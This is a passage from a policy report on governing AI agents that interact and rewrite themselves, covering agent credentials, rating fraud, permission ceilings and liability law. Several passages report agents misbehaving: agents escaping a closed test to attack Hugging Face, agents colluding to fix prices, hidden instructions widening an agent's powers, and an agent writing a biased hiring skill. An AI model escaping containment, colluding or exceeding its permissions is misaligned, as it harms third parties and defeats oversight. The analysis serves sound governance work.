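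### Can groups of agents regulate themselves?

*Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) proposes that freely formed groups of agents could produce a wider range of ideas than people do and develop norms that discourage bad behaviour. If so, contact between agents would itself be a safety measure.

The researchers began by simulating a cocktail party, inside their own program, for ten agents all running on Claude 2.1. The agents had no assigned roles. In each of 30 rounds they could invite one another to talk, accept or decline, and leave when they liked. They settled into small circles, and pairs that talked often moved away from the group's usual subjects.

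The agents then had to write sentences of up to 40 words, each containing seven unrelated words. Lai and colleagues scored how much the sentences varied in meaning. A single agent scored 0.078 and pairs that had formed by themselves scored 0.091, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pairs that the researchers made from the most distant agents scored 0.110, significantly higher than the single agent. The gain in diversity therefore depended on the researchers choosing the pairs.

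The self-formed pairs also followed the rules of the task more often. About 95% of their sentences were valid, compared with 82% for the single agent. But this improvement may have had nothing to do with socialising, since two agents can check each other's work and the experiment had no pairs that had skipped the party.

The evidence for self-regulation comes from a game with a better comparison. Two agents each receive $100 and choose how much to put in a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.3 and splits it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 65 cents to each agent. Contributing therefore raises the pair's total, but the contributor always loses 35 cents on the dollar. If both contribute everything, each ends with $130. If one contributes everything and its partner contributes nothing, the contributor ends with $65 and the partner with $165.

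Agents that had not attended the party contributed $72.50 on average, while two pairs from the party contributed $87.80 and $97. Lai and colleagues then had agents play against a partner that contributed nothing. After that, contributions fell to $34 among agents without a shared history. In two groups from the party, contributions fell from $100 to $79.75 and $86.75, and the drop didn't spread to the next agents in line.

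This shows that friendly contact can make cooperation more resilient, at least among copies of one old model. It is weaker evidence that agents can regulate each other, because they could not punish or exclude the cheat. Continued generosity can also cost an agent money. If the next partner also contributes nothing, an agent that puts in $79.75 ends with about $72, while one that puts in $34 ends with about $88. On the open internet, where cheats can keep returning under new names, the more trusting agent would be the better target.

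Cooperation among agents isn't always good for people. In Anthropic's market game, the sellers' agents cooperated to fix prices, which would have made customers pay more. Emergence's towns suggest that contact can spread crime as easily as kindness. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a group may fail to develop protective norms, that harmful agents may become central to it, and that betrayal by a trusted member may do more damage than an attack by a stranger. They describe their experiments as exploratory and call for research, which a laboratory can do without letting its agents interact in the open.

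### The agents' own interests

Some philosophers have a different concern, that containment might wrong the agents. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a kind of agency that matters morally. They want companies to start assessing their systems for signs of this. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims note that safety measures such as constraint, surveillance and alteration would raise serious ethical questions if applied to humans. They find a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI systems, and recommend looking for measures that do both.

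Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, objected in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025) that there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious. He called concern for their welfare premature and dangerous, because systems that merely seem conscious could deepen people's delusions and lead them to campaign for AI rights. Long, Sebo and colleagues could reply that they don't claim current systems are conscious. Their argument depends only on a realistic chance that some soon will be, which a lack of present evidence doesn't rule out.

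Even if an agent had moral status, isolating it would wrong it only if contact with others were good for it. People suffer in solitary confinement because they need company. A model trained on human writing can write about loneliness without having that need. The agents at the cocktail party returned to familiar partners, but they may have done so only because their prompts included their earlier conversations.

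Agents could also have companionship without internet access, since the dozens of agents in one company's system can talk to one another. And if agents have interests, those interests presumably include protection from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its own memory for an impostor. Someone who worried about that agent's welfare would have a reason to keep such people away from it.

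### Beyond interaction

The arguments from usefulness and power support letting agents interact to complete a task. Ines's agent needs to reach Omar's agent to trade a hotel room, and shoppers need their agents to reach shops, but the agents don't need to chat afterwards for either purpose. Usefulness also supports some shallow self-modification. An agent that records which hotels broke their promises will make better bookings, and Ines can read and correct the record. This benefit doesn't depend on letting the agent change its spending limit or standing instructions.

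The argument from learning gives researchers a reason to study contact between agents that isn't part of an assigned task, because such contact can produce habits and factions that nobody planned. It gives an ordinary owner much less reason to allow this contact, since researchers learn little from a private agent's conversations if nobody keeps the records. Researchers can study self-modification in closed systems, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, and can add agents from several companies to see how changes spread between models.

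Only the argument from the agents' own interests could justify letting them meet for its own sake. It might also justify giving agents some say over how people alter them, although that is different from letting them rewrite themselves. The argument depends on whether any agent has interests and whether open contact would serve them, and neither is known yet. A developer who takes the possibility seriously could begin by giving contained agents company and keeping copies of their memories, which would cost little and put nobody outside at risk.

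## What would make a permission enforceable

Rules about agents, whether they forbid open contact or allow it on conditions, matter only if somebody can enforce them against owners who would rather ignore them. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that anyone can copy, and people can download capable models and run them without the developer's consent. A government could order OpenClaw's foundation to stop distributing the program, but the copies on people's laptops would still work.

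### Could anyone enforce a ban?

How enforceable a permission is depends on the activity. Conversations between agents on a public forum are visible, and a court can order the forum to close. Emails between agents are harder to detect because they look much like emails between people. Self-modification is the hardest to police, because for an OpenClaw agent it often means saving a sentence in a text file. Officials would have to inspect private computers to enforce a ban on this.

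Enforcement is more practical at the services agents depend on, although each of these misses some agents.

| Who can act | What they can do | Agents they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Close an account or refuse certain uses | Agents that run on downloaded models |
| Cloud host | Shut down a rented machine | Agents on their owners' own computers |
| Platform where agents meet | Remove or slow down accounts | Agents posing as people, and agents that meet elsewhere |
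| Payment service | Decline or cap payments | Agents that spend nothing or pay some other way, such as in cryptocurrency |
| Owner | Stop the agent and restore its files | Everyone else's agents, and any the owner has forgotten |

Ines's agent uses a commercial model and her bank card, so the model provider could stop it and her bank could block its spending. If an agent runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer and buys nothing, only its owner and the platforms it visits can restrict it.

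A ban would stop many ordinary agents but miss those with the most determined owners. That objection isn't decisive, since laws against fraud also miss some fraudsters, and having fewer agents outside closed deployments would leave fewer contacts through which a harmful change could spread. But the remaining agents would be the worst governed, and the ban would burden only the owners who obeyed it.

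Conditions on access are easier to enforce. A restaurant can refuse bookings from any agent that lacks a certain credential, and nobody has to find the agent or switch it off. The agent's owner can still do as he likes on his own machine, but he has a reason to comply if he wants the agent to book a table. The restaurant needs a way to check the credential.

### From a credential to a name

China has built one of the most complete systems for this. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, described it in July, when its public launch was due by the end of September. Several of them work for state bodies involved in the system, and they report no measurements of how well it works. If Ines used it, the process would run as follows:

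1. Ines proves her identity once, with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but not her name, to a separate body, the State Information Center.
2. Her agent creates two linked keys. It signs messages with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The center registers the public key and issues a credential linking it to a verified person.
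3. When the agent contacts a restaurant that requires a credential, it generates a fresh proof. The restaurant's software learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who, and keeps a record.
4. If the center revokes the credential, the restaurant's next check fails.
5. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority can order the center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry's service to match it to a name.

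Joining is voluntary, so the pressure to join depends on how many services require a credential. Helper agents that Ines's agent starts can use its key, so a trace leads to the whole group rather than to the helper that caused the trouble.

Parts of a system for enforcing permissions exist separately. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the technology for proving which program is running within a company is ready for production, and that the payments company Block already uses it. It found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through a chain of agents, such as from a person to her agent to that agent's helper. In one survey it cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Cancelling a shared key to stop one agent cuts off all the others that use it.

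Revocation is also difficult when many unconnected services accept a credential. Reid and colleagues explain that an issuer can't reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly instead. A credential that lasts an hour limits misuse to an hour, but an agent that runs for a year has to renew it 8,760 times and stops working whenever the issuer is offline. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a proposed internet standard for revoking access tokens globally, but the standard is still a draft.

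### One owner with forty identities

A credential shows who an agent is, but a stranger also wants to know whether it behaves well. Marketplaces usually use ratings for this, but one owner can fake them by creating many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack.

Suppose Viktor runs an agent that sells concert tickets and often fails to deliver them. Three real customers each give it one star. Viktor then registers 39 more agents, and each gives the seller five stars. The average rises from 1 to 4.7, so the seller looks popular to Ines's agent, and the three bad ratings look like bad luck. If the marketplace knew that all forty agents belonged to Viktor, it could ignore the ratings he gave himself, and the average would fall back to 1.

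Viktor could still pay five people to register agents in their own names. Their five-star ratings would raise the average to 3.5, so linking identities to owners makes the fraud smaller and more expensive but doesn't end it. Linking also doesn't help against somebody who hijacks other people's agents and rates himself through them.

This kind of fraud is already common. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, an open system for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. By May it had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, but on each, at most 15% had a valid registration that gave other agents an address to contact. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fakes. On the worst-affected blockchain, removing their reviews left 87% of rated agents with no valid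 feedback. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

Payment records offer a defence that doesn't require anyone's name. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by how closely payments connect it to businesses the buyer already trusts. If Ines has paid a certain hotel, and other customers of that hotel have paid a ticket seller, the seller's rating rises for her. Viktor's fake customers add little to a rating unless they also spend money at businesses she uses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers with similar histories.

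That is a big improvement, but the sums are still small. The 66 million payments in the data totaled $6.1 million, an average of about nine cents each, so a fraudster planning one large theft might easily afford the attack. The method also can't help a buyer who has no payment history.

### When an approved agent changes itself

Otsuka and colleagues point out that today's credentials authenticate an agent but not its contents. The restaurant can check that it is dealing with Ines's agent, but not which instructions the agent now follows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. Its credential stays the same, even though it had fewer abilities when it was approved. If a hidden instruction caused the installation, the agent keeps the extra abilities for the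 rest of the session.

The strictest remedy is to approve the agent again after every change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) does this with a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's list of skills. The issuer writes the hash into the agent's certificate, and software recalculates it while the agent runs. If any skill has changed, the hashes differ and the agent loses its access. Changes to memory don't affect the hash, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests including memory and instructions as well.

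A code calculated only from an agent's skills would have kept matching while the coding agent in the experiments by Shao and colleagues lost much of its caution, because the loss came through its saved memories. But if the code also covers memory, an agent that saves two notes a day needs two new approvals a day, and Ines would probably soon be approving them without reading them.

Another approach is to let the agent change within limits. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that the owner set a ceiling on the agent's permissions, which nothing the agent does or learns can raise. Below the ceiling, the agent can give up permissions freely but needs evidence to gain them. For example, Ines might set a ceiling of $50 per deposit and start her agent at $10. After twenty bookings without a problem, the software could let it pay $30 without asking, but no note in its memory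 could raise that limit above $50. *InterSAGE* (2026) would write the maximum permissions into the credential, so that other agents could check them too.

The ceiling is useless if the agent can edit it, and an OpenClaw agent can edit its approval settings by default. The ceiling also doesn't prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions, as in the memory attack IMDA describes.

Continuous monitoring can catch such combinations because it tracks what the agent does. Nvidia sells a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring, as Jadhav reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). But monitoring usually raises an alarm after the behaviour has begun, and somebody still has to respond. OpenAI's staff were slow to respond in September, and Ines has no staff who could.

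For a personal assistant, a fixed ceiling is the best default, because it takes little effort from the owner and still holds after hundreds of notes. A new tool should need separate approval, since it lets the agent do things it couldn't do before. Under the rules in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent can't change a skill during a session without a person's approval, and the changed skill must be verified again before the next session. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which is about robots, treats adding a skill as a change of identity but updating an existing one as routine. That means fewer approvals, but a new version can also be harmful.

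The restaurant still can't tell from any of this whether it is dealing with the same agent as last month. *Governable Individuals* (2026), also about robots, notes that rechecking an agent after each change keeps the evidence current but gives up a lasting identity. Ratings depend on such an identity. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't address replaced code. Viktor could earn good ratings with honest software and then swap it for different software.

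*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides responsibility for keeping credentials current. Model developers should announce material changes to a model, agent developers should build the credential system, and whoever deploys the agent should have it checked again when it changes. In a company, a security team can arrange that check. People who host their own agents have to arrange it themselves, and they may not know that anything has changed.

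### Caps, signatures and circuit breakers

Some controls work even if nobody knows how the agent has changed. A spending cap is the simplest, though it can fail when several agents share one. Suppose Ines has $100 left in her monthly budget and two helper agents each find an $80 deal. If both check the budget before either pays, they spend $160. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money before approving a payment, so that the second helper finds only $20 left.

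Payment companies have already built related controls. Google's payment protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a specific transaction, and Visa's protocol lets a merchant verify an agent. Mastercard's service, which Reid and colleagues say launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. These controls cover only harm that involves a payment, so they wouldn't stop an agent from sending Ines's medical records to a stranger.

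Rate limits restrict how many actions an account can take in a given time. They took effect at once on Moltbook, but an owner can get around them by opening more accounts. With a limit of 30 posts an hour, Viktor's forty agents can publish 1,200 posts an hour. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes giving new identities very little influence at first, notes that creating agent identities costs almost nothing and recommends rate limits as an additional defence. Limits work much better if they apply to each owner rather than each account.

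Signing makes it safer to use tools from strangers, because an agent can check that nobody has altered a release since its publisher signed it. As with a signed Agent Card, the signature doesn't show that the tool is safe, so Reid and colleagues also want the registries where agents find tools to vet them, withdraw bad ones and alert users quickly.

A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measurement passes a threshold. An owner might stop an agent that uses its tools more than 50 times in a minute, and a marketplace might slow all trading before suspending it. Reid and colleagues advise keeping a marketplace's thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

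These breakers fail when trouble is spread across platforms. Suppose a popular tool begins passing harmful instructions to agents on eight platforms, each of which halts traffic at 50 suspicious messages an hour. If each platform receives 30, none halts traffic, although the total is 240. If one platform detects the problem and halts, the other seven continue. To end the outbreak, the platforms would have to pool their counts and halt together, and every registry that lists the tool would have to remove it.

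No standards body has brought the operators together to organise a joint halt, according to Reid and colleagues, and an operator has little reason to go first. A false alarm would hurt its business and might lead to lawsuits, while most of the benefit of a correct one would go to others. A joint halt would also need its own safeguards, since anybody who could trigger it falsely could shut down honest trade on all eight platforms.

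### Who would have to build the rest

China is furthest along with a public identity system. Li reported in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had released seven national standards covering how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. In September, Xiamen became the second city, after Beijing, to begin trials of a centre that registers agents and checks their identities, according to Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). The US standards agency NIST was publishing design principles in October, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

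| Measure | Where it stands | Who would have to build the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent credentials | In use inside some companies, but self-hosted agents have no widely trusted issuer | A standards body, probably with government money |
| Link to an accountable owner | Built in China; elsewhere mostly limited to one vendor's customers | Governments or independent issuers |
| Tracing authority through several agents | Only specified, in drafts | Internet standards bodies |
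| Revocation across services | Only specified, in drafts | Standards bodies, and every service that checks credentials |
| Ratings that resist fakes | Missing, though researchers have tested a method on past payments | Marketplaces, working together |
| Re-approval and fixed ceilings | Only specified, in research papers | Makers of agent software |
| Spending controls | Exist | Payment services, to extend them to more agents |
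| Rate limits | Exist for accounts, but rarely apply to owners | Platforms, once they can link accounts to owners |
| Signed tools | The method exists, but agent tools need wider use of it | Tool publishers and registries |
| Circuit breakers | Exist within single markets; missing across platforms | Platforms jointly, with legal protection from governments |

### Privacy and the advantage of large firms

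Linking every agent to a person could create a record of almost everything people do through agents. A shop could recognise a customer who would rather browse anonymously, and a government could find out whose agent collected documents for a journalist.

The Chinese system protects people's privacy from businesses much better than from the state. A business never learns the owner's name, and neither the ministry's service nor the State Information Center can by itself match an agent to a person, though the center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. But both bodies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both can identify anyone. They conclude that such a system is unsafe where courts can't be shown to restrain the authorities, and leave open whether that applies to China.

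People could instead hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal, as with the European Union's planned digital wallet, but then someone whose agent causes harm could refuse to be identified. Issuers could also encrypt the link between an agent and a person so that several independent bodies would have to cooperate to reveal it. That would protect better against abuse but be harder to run, and governments would probably appoint those bodies anyway.

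Hiding owners from businesses also makes fake ratings harder to detect. If a marketplace learns only that a verified person is behind each of Viktor's forty agents, it can't tell that they all have the same owner. It would need a code that is the same for all his agents on that marketplace and different everywhere else. The ministry's service already uses this technique, giving each organisation that relies on it a different reference number for the same person, but the proofs that agents show to businesses are designed to reveal less.

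The other objection is that identification favours large firms. They can afford to register thousands of agents and comply with several countries' rules, and some of them would issue the credentials. Reid and colleagues cite a warning that identity systems could lock customers into one vendor. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, want systems that work together so that nobody depends on a single agent or platform. They also warn that a record of who did what isn't enough if powerful companies decide how to divide responsibility. A free public issuer would reduce the cost for small developers, but it wouldn't stop a platform from using credentials to shut out rivals' agents, as Amazon could.

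These costs are a good reason not to demand identification for everything. A restaurant doesn't need to know who is asking about its opening hours. For a booking, it could accept either a credential or a $20 deposit, which an anonymous customer would get back by showing up. Viktor would have to put down $800 to hold tables with all forty of his agents, and he would lose it if nobody came. A deposit can't replace a credential when an agent could do more damage than its owner can pay for.

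## What laws and proposed rules allow

A credential can help a victim identify an agent's owner, but the law determines what the owner owes. Most rules that apply to agents are general laws on contracts, products, personal data and computer crime. The newer rules for AI are mostly written for companies that test a product, release it and update it from time to time. They are a poor fit for agents that deal with strangers and rewrite themselves.

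### Who answers for an agent's dealings with strangers

Ines's agent and the restaurant's agent agreed on a table at 8:45 with a deposit, and neither Ines nor anyone at the restaurant read the messages. In most of the United States, that is probably a binding contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The Act lets a person cancel after making a mistake with someone else's automated system if the system gave no chance to correct it. But the mistake has to be the person's own, so this may not help Ines if her software made it.

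Businesses have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

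It is harder to decide what should happen when two programs make an absurd deal. Singapore's highest court considered such a deal in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at its fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. The buying was also automated. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Most of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held Quoine liable.

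That approach suits a program that does exactly what its programmer wrote. If Ines's agent composes its own offer of $5,000 for a table, no programmer chose the price, and Ines may not have known about it. A court would need another test, such as whether the restaurant's owner should have realised something had gone wrong, though he may not have read the messages either.

British regulators have focused on the companies that sell or use agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the authorities for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. In its summary of a DRCF paper, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that a shop's AI assistant could raise concerns for all four at once. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) reports the competition authority's position that businesses remain responsible for what their agents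 say and do.

On 30 October the four DRCF regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. In a DRCF letter to ministers on 16 November, they set out what they expected of firms launching such products. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He also points out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, where a mistake could be much more serious than losing a restaurant deposit.

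Meta launched its assistant Muse in Britain eight days after the letter. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the regulators published warnings within hours. The head of the data protection authority said users must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The financial regulator, the FCA, addressed the expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

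The regulators' position gives a customer someone to complain to, but it doesn't settle who pays when several companies contributed to the harm. In April the forum had warned that autonomous systems were making liability, consent and user control less clear, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The position also depends on there being a business to regulate. The restaurant owes Ines duties under consumer law, but if her self-hosted agent misleads the restaurant, the restaurant's owner has to rely on ordinary contract law against a private individual.

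Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, advises organisations to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, keep named people accountable, and explain the agent's limits to its users. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do whether or not they follow it. A judge deciding whether a company was careless might also ask why it had ignored official advice.

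China has put more effort into making agents traceable. In June it approved its seven standards for connecting agents, partly because agents lacked trustworthy identities, according to *AI代理2026社交網絡* (張, 2026). The article also says that a signed card in the A2A connection standard shows who published an agent but not whom it is acting for. Technical standards can help a court find the responsible person, but they don't determine how much that person owes.

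When agents socialise, the most relevant laws are those on data protection and online safety. European data protection law exempts purely personal activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's top court held that the exemption did not cover a church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a public web page. If Ines's agent wrote about her friends on Moltbook, she probably couldn't rely on the exemption. Britain's Online Safety Act treats content that users post with automated tools as the users' own, so a forum for agents may have the same duty to deal with illegal posts as a forum for people. These laws cover what agents disclose or publish, but don't restrict harmless chat, even if no owner asked for it.

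### The gap around model developers

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models. Suppose a hidden instruction in a stranger's message makes Ines's agent delete another customer's records. The stranger is responsible but may be impossible to find, and Ines may have taken reasonable care. OpenClaw's foundation gives its software away, and the company that supplied the model can argue that it neither wrote the instruction nor gave the agent access to the records.

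The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as an unwanted booking. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw. A company that builds a paid service on such software is not exempt for its own product.

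The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault for harm caused by AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving most of these disputes to national law.

### When self-change creates a new product

Under the EU AI Act, a "high-risk" AI system needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after release, including one it makes to itself. A change is substantial if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The rule applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices.

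The Act has an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts:

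1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, all of which have to keep the device within its intended use.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it, including what happens if a test fails.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

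For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state how many images the company will test the software on and how many tumours the software may miss. If the company later wanted the software to detect fractures too, it would need a new application, because the plan covered only new scanners.

A company might use an agent that writes its own skills to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. One skill lets the agent read a new file format. If the agent still extracts the same information as before, the skill affects neither compliance nor purpose, so the company can keep using the system. A second skill lowers the rank of applicants with gaps in their employment. This could disadvantage women who took maternity leave, and nobody planned it, so it is probably a substantial modification.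 A third skill monitors the productivity of people the company has already hired, which changes the system's purpose.

The test gives sensible results for all three examples because it is based on the effect of a change rather than its technical depth, so a saved note could be a substantial modification while a large rewrite might not be.

But somebody has to notice the effect, and the agent could write the employment-gap skill overnight and use it for months before anyone looked. The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its legal provider, with all of a provider's duties. This rule is written for modifications made by a person or company, so if the employer only left self-editing switched on, it is unclear whether the employer or the original supplier would have to assess the system again.

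The supplier might avoid the problem by specifying in advance what kinds of skills the agent can write. A plan that allows any skill the agent finds useful is too broad, because it doesn't determine anything. Under a narrower plan based on the FDA's model, the agent might be allowed to write skills for reading new file formats, provided that each one passes a fixed test before use. The test could run automatically whenever the agent wrote such a skill, so a person wouldn't need to approve each one.

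The total change a plan permits depends on which version the software uses for comparison. Suppose the plan includes 2,000 test applications and allows the share of women on the shortlist to fall by at most one percentage point. The agent writes five skills, each lowering the share by 0.8 points. If the software compares each version with the previous one, all five pass and the share falls by four points. If it compares each version with the one the supplier originally assessed, it blocks the second skill because the total drop would be 1.6 points. The FDA's requirement to consider the combined effect of changes addresses this problem.

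Change plans therefore work for skills that somebody can describe and test beforehand, but they are much less useful for an agent valued mainly for solving problems nobody foresaw. A supplier could let such an agent write unplanned skills in a sandbox, then assess them before allowing their use, but the agent would adapt much more slowly.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

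According to the preamble of the Product Liability Directive, when a system's continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the modified product counts as newly released on the date of the change. The ten-year limit on claims then starts again. For general-purpose models, the Commission usually treats someone who retrains a model as its legal provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An agent that fine-tuned a downloaded model on a rented machine would use far less.

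None of the AI Act's rules on modification apply to Ines's agent as long as it only books tables and answers her mail. Those are not high-risk uses, and the Act's duties for people who use AI systems do not cover purely personal activity. She may let it rewrite its notes, instructions and skills any number of times.

### Whether Europe's law reaches closed deployments

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before its release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. That definition does not fit an agent's escape from a closed test well. OpenAI's agents were in a closed test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model.

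Some lawyers disagree with the European Commission about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during development or testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged escapes of this kind. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions, along with the Commission's comparison of the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

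The comparison with virus laboratories supports the policy better than it supports the legal argument. Countries regulate these laboratories because of what might escape, but the rules apply before anything escapes. According to the official, the Commission could act against OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face but could not have enforced the Act during the test, when better isolation would have prevented the attack.

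The Commission could also point to the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. A company that already sells such a model in the EU has this duty, but it is unclear whether the duty extends to a different model that the company has not yet released. If it does, the research exemption is much narrower than Scannell suggests.

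The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It first used them that month, when it asked leading developers, which it didn't name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

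Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual sales. No authority has yet found that either company broke the Act.

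*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. She may be right about developers who also sell models in Europe. Her position is harder to defend for a laboratory that never releases anything there, because the EU's AI Act would have to treat an accidental escape as putting a product on the market.

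### Internal use under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

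The law requires companies to explain how they manage risk, but it doesn't require a particular level of isolation or make companies get permission before running a test. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with this law, applies its assessments to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that involve evading oversight. Apart from self-improvement, the framework's levels for loss of control "remain exploratory", so a company can comply with the law while still working out how to measure the danger.

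The reporting rules would also not cover many escapes. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, which the July attack on Hugging Face did not. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Investigators found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people, so OpenAI could argue that even this attack was not reportable under the law.

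California was able to sue OpenAI without that law. Its suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong reason to isolate their tests, even where AI-specific rules exempt them. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, and a judgment in this case could take years.

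Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has brought a separate case under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The law generally requires that someone knowingly gained access without permission. The appeals court in the Perplexity case attributed access to the user, but no user directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ran them but didn't know at the time that they were responsible, so knowing access looks difficult to prove. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

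### What companies and advisers propose

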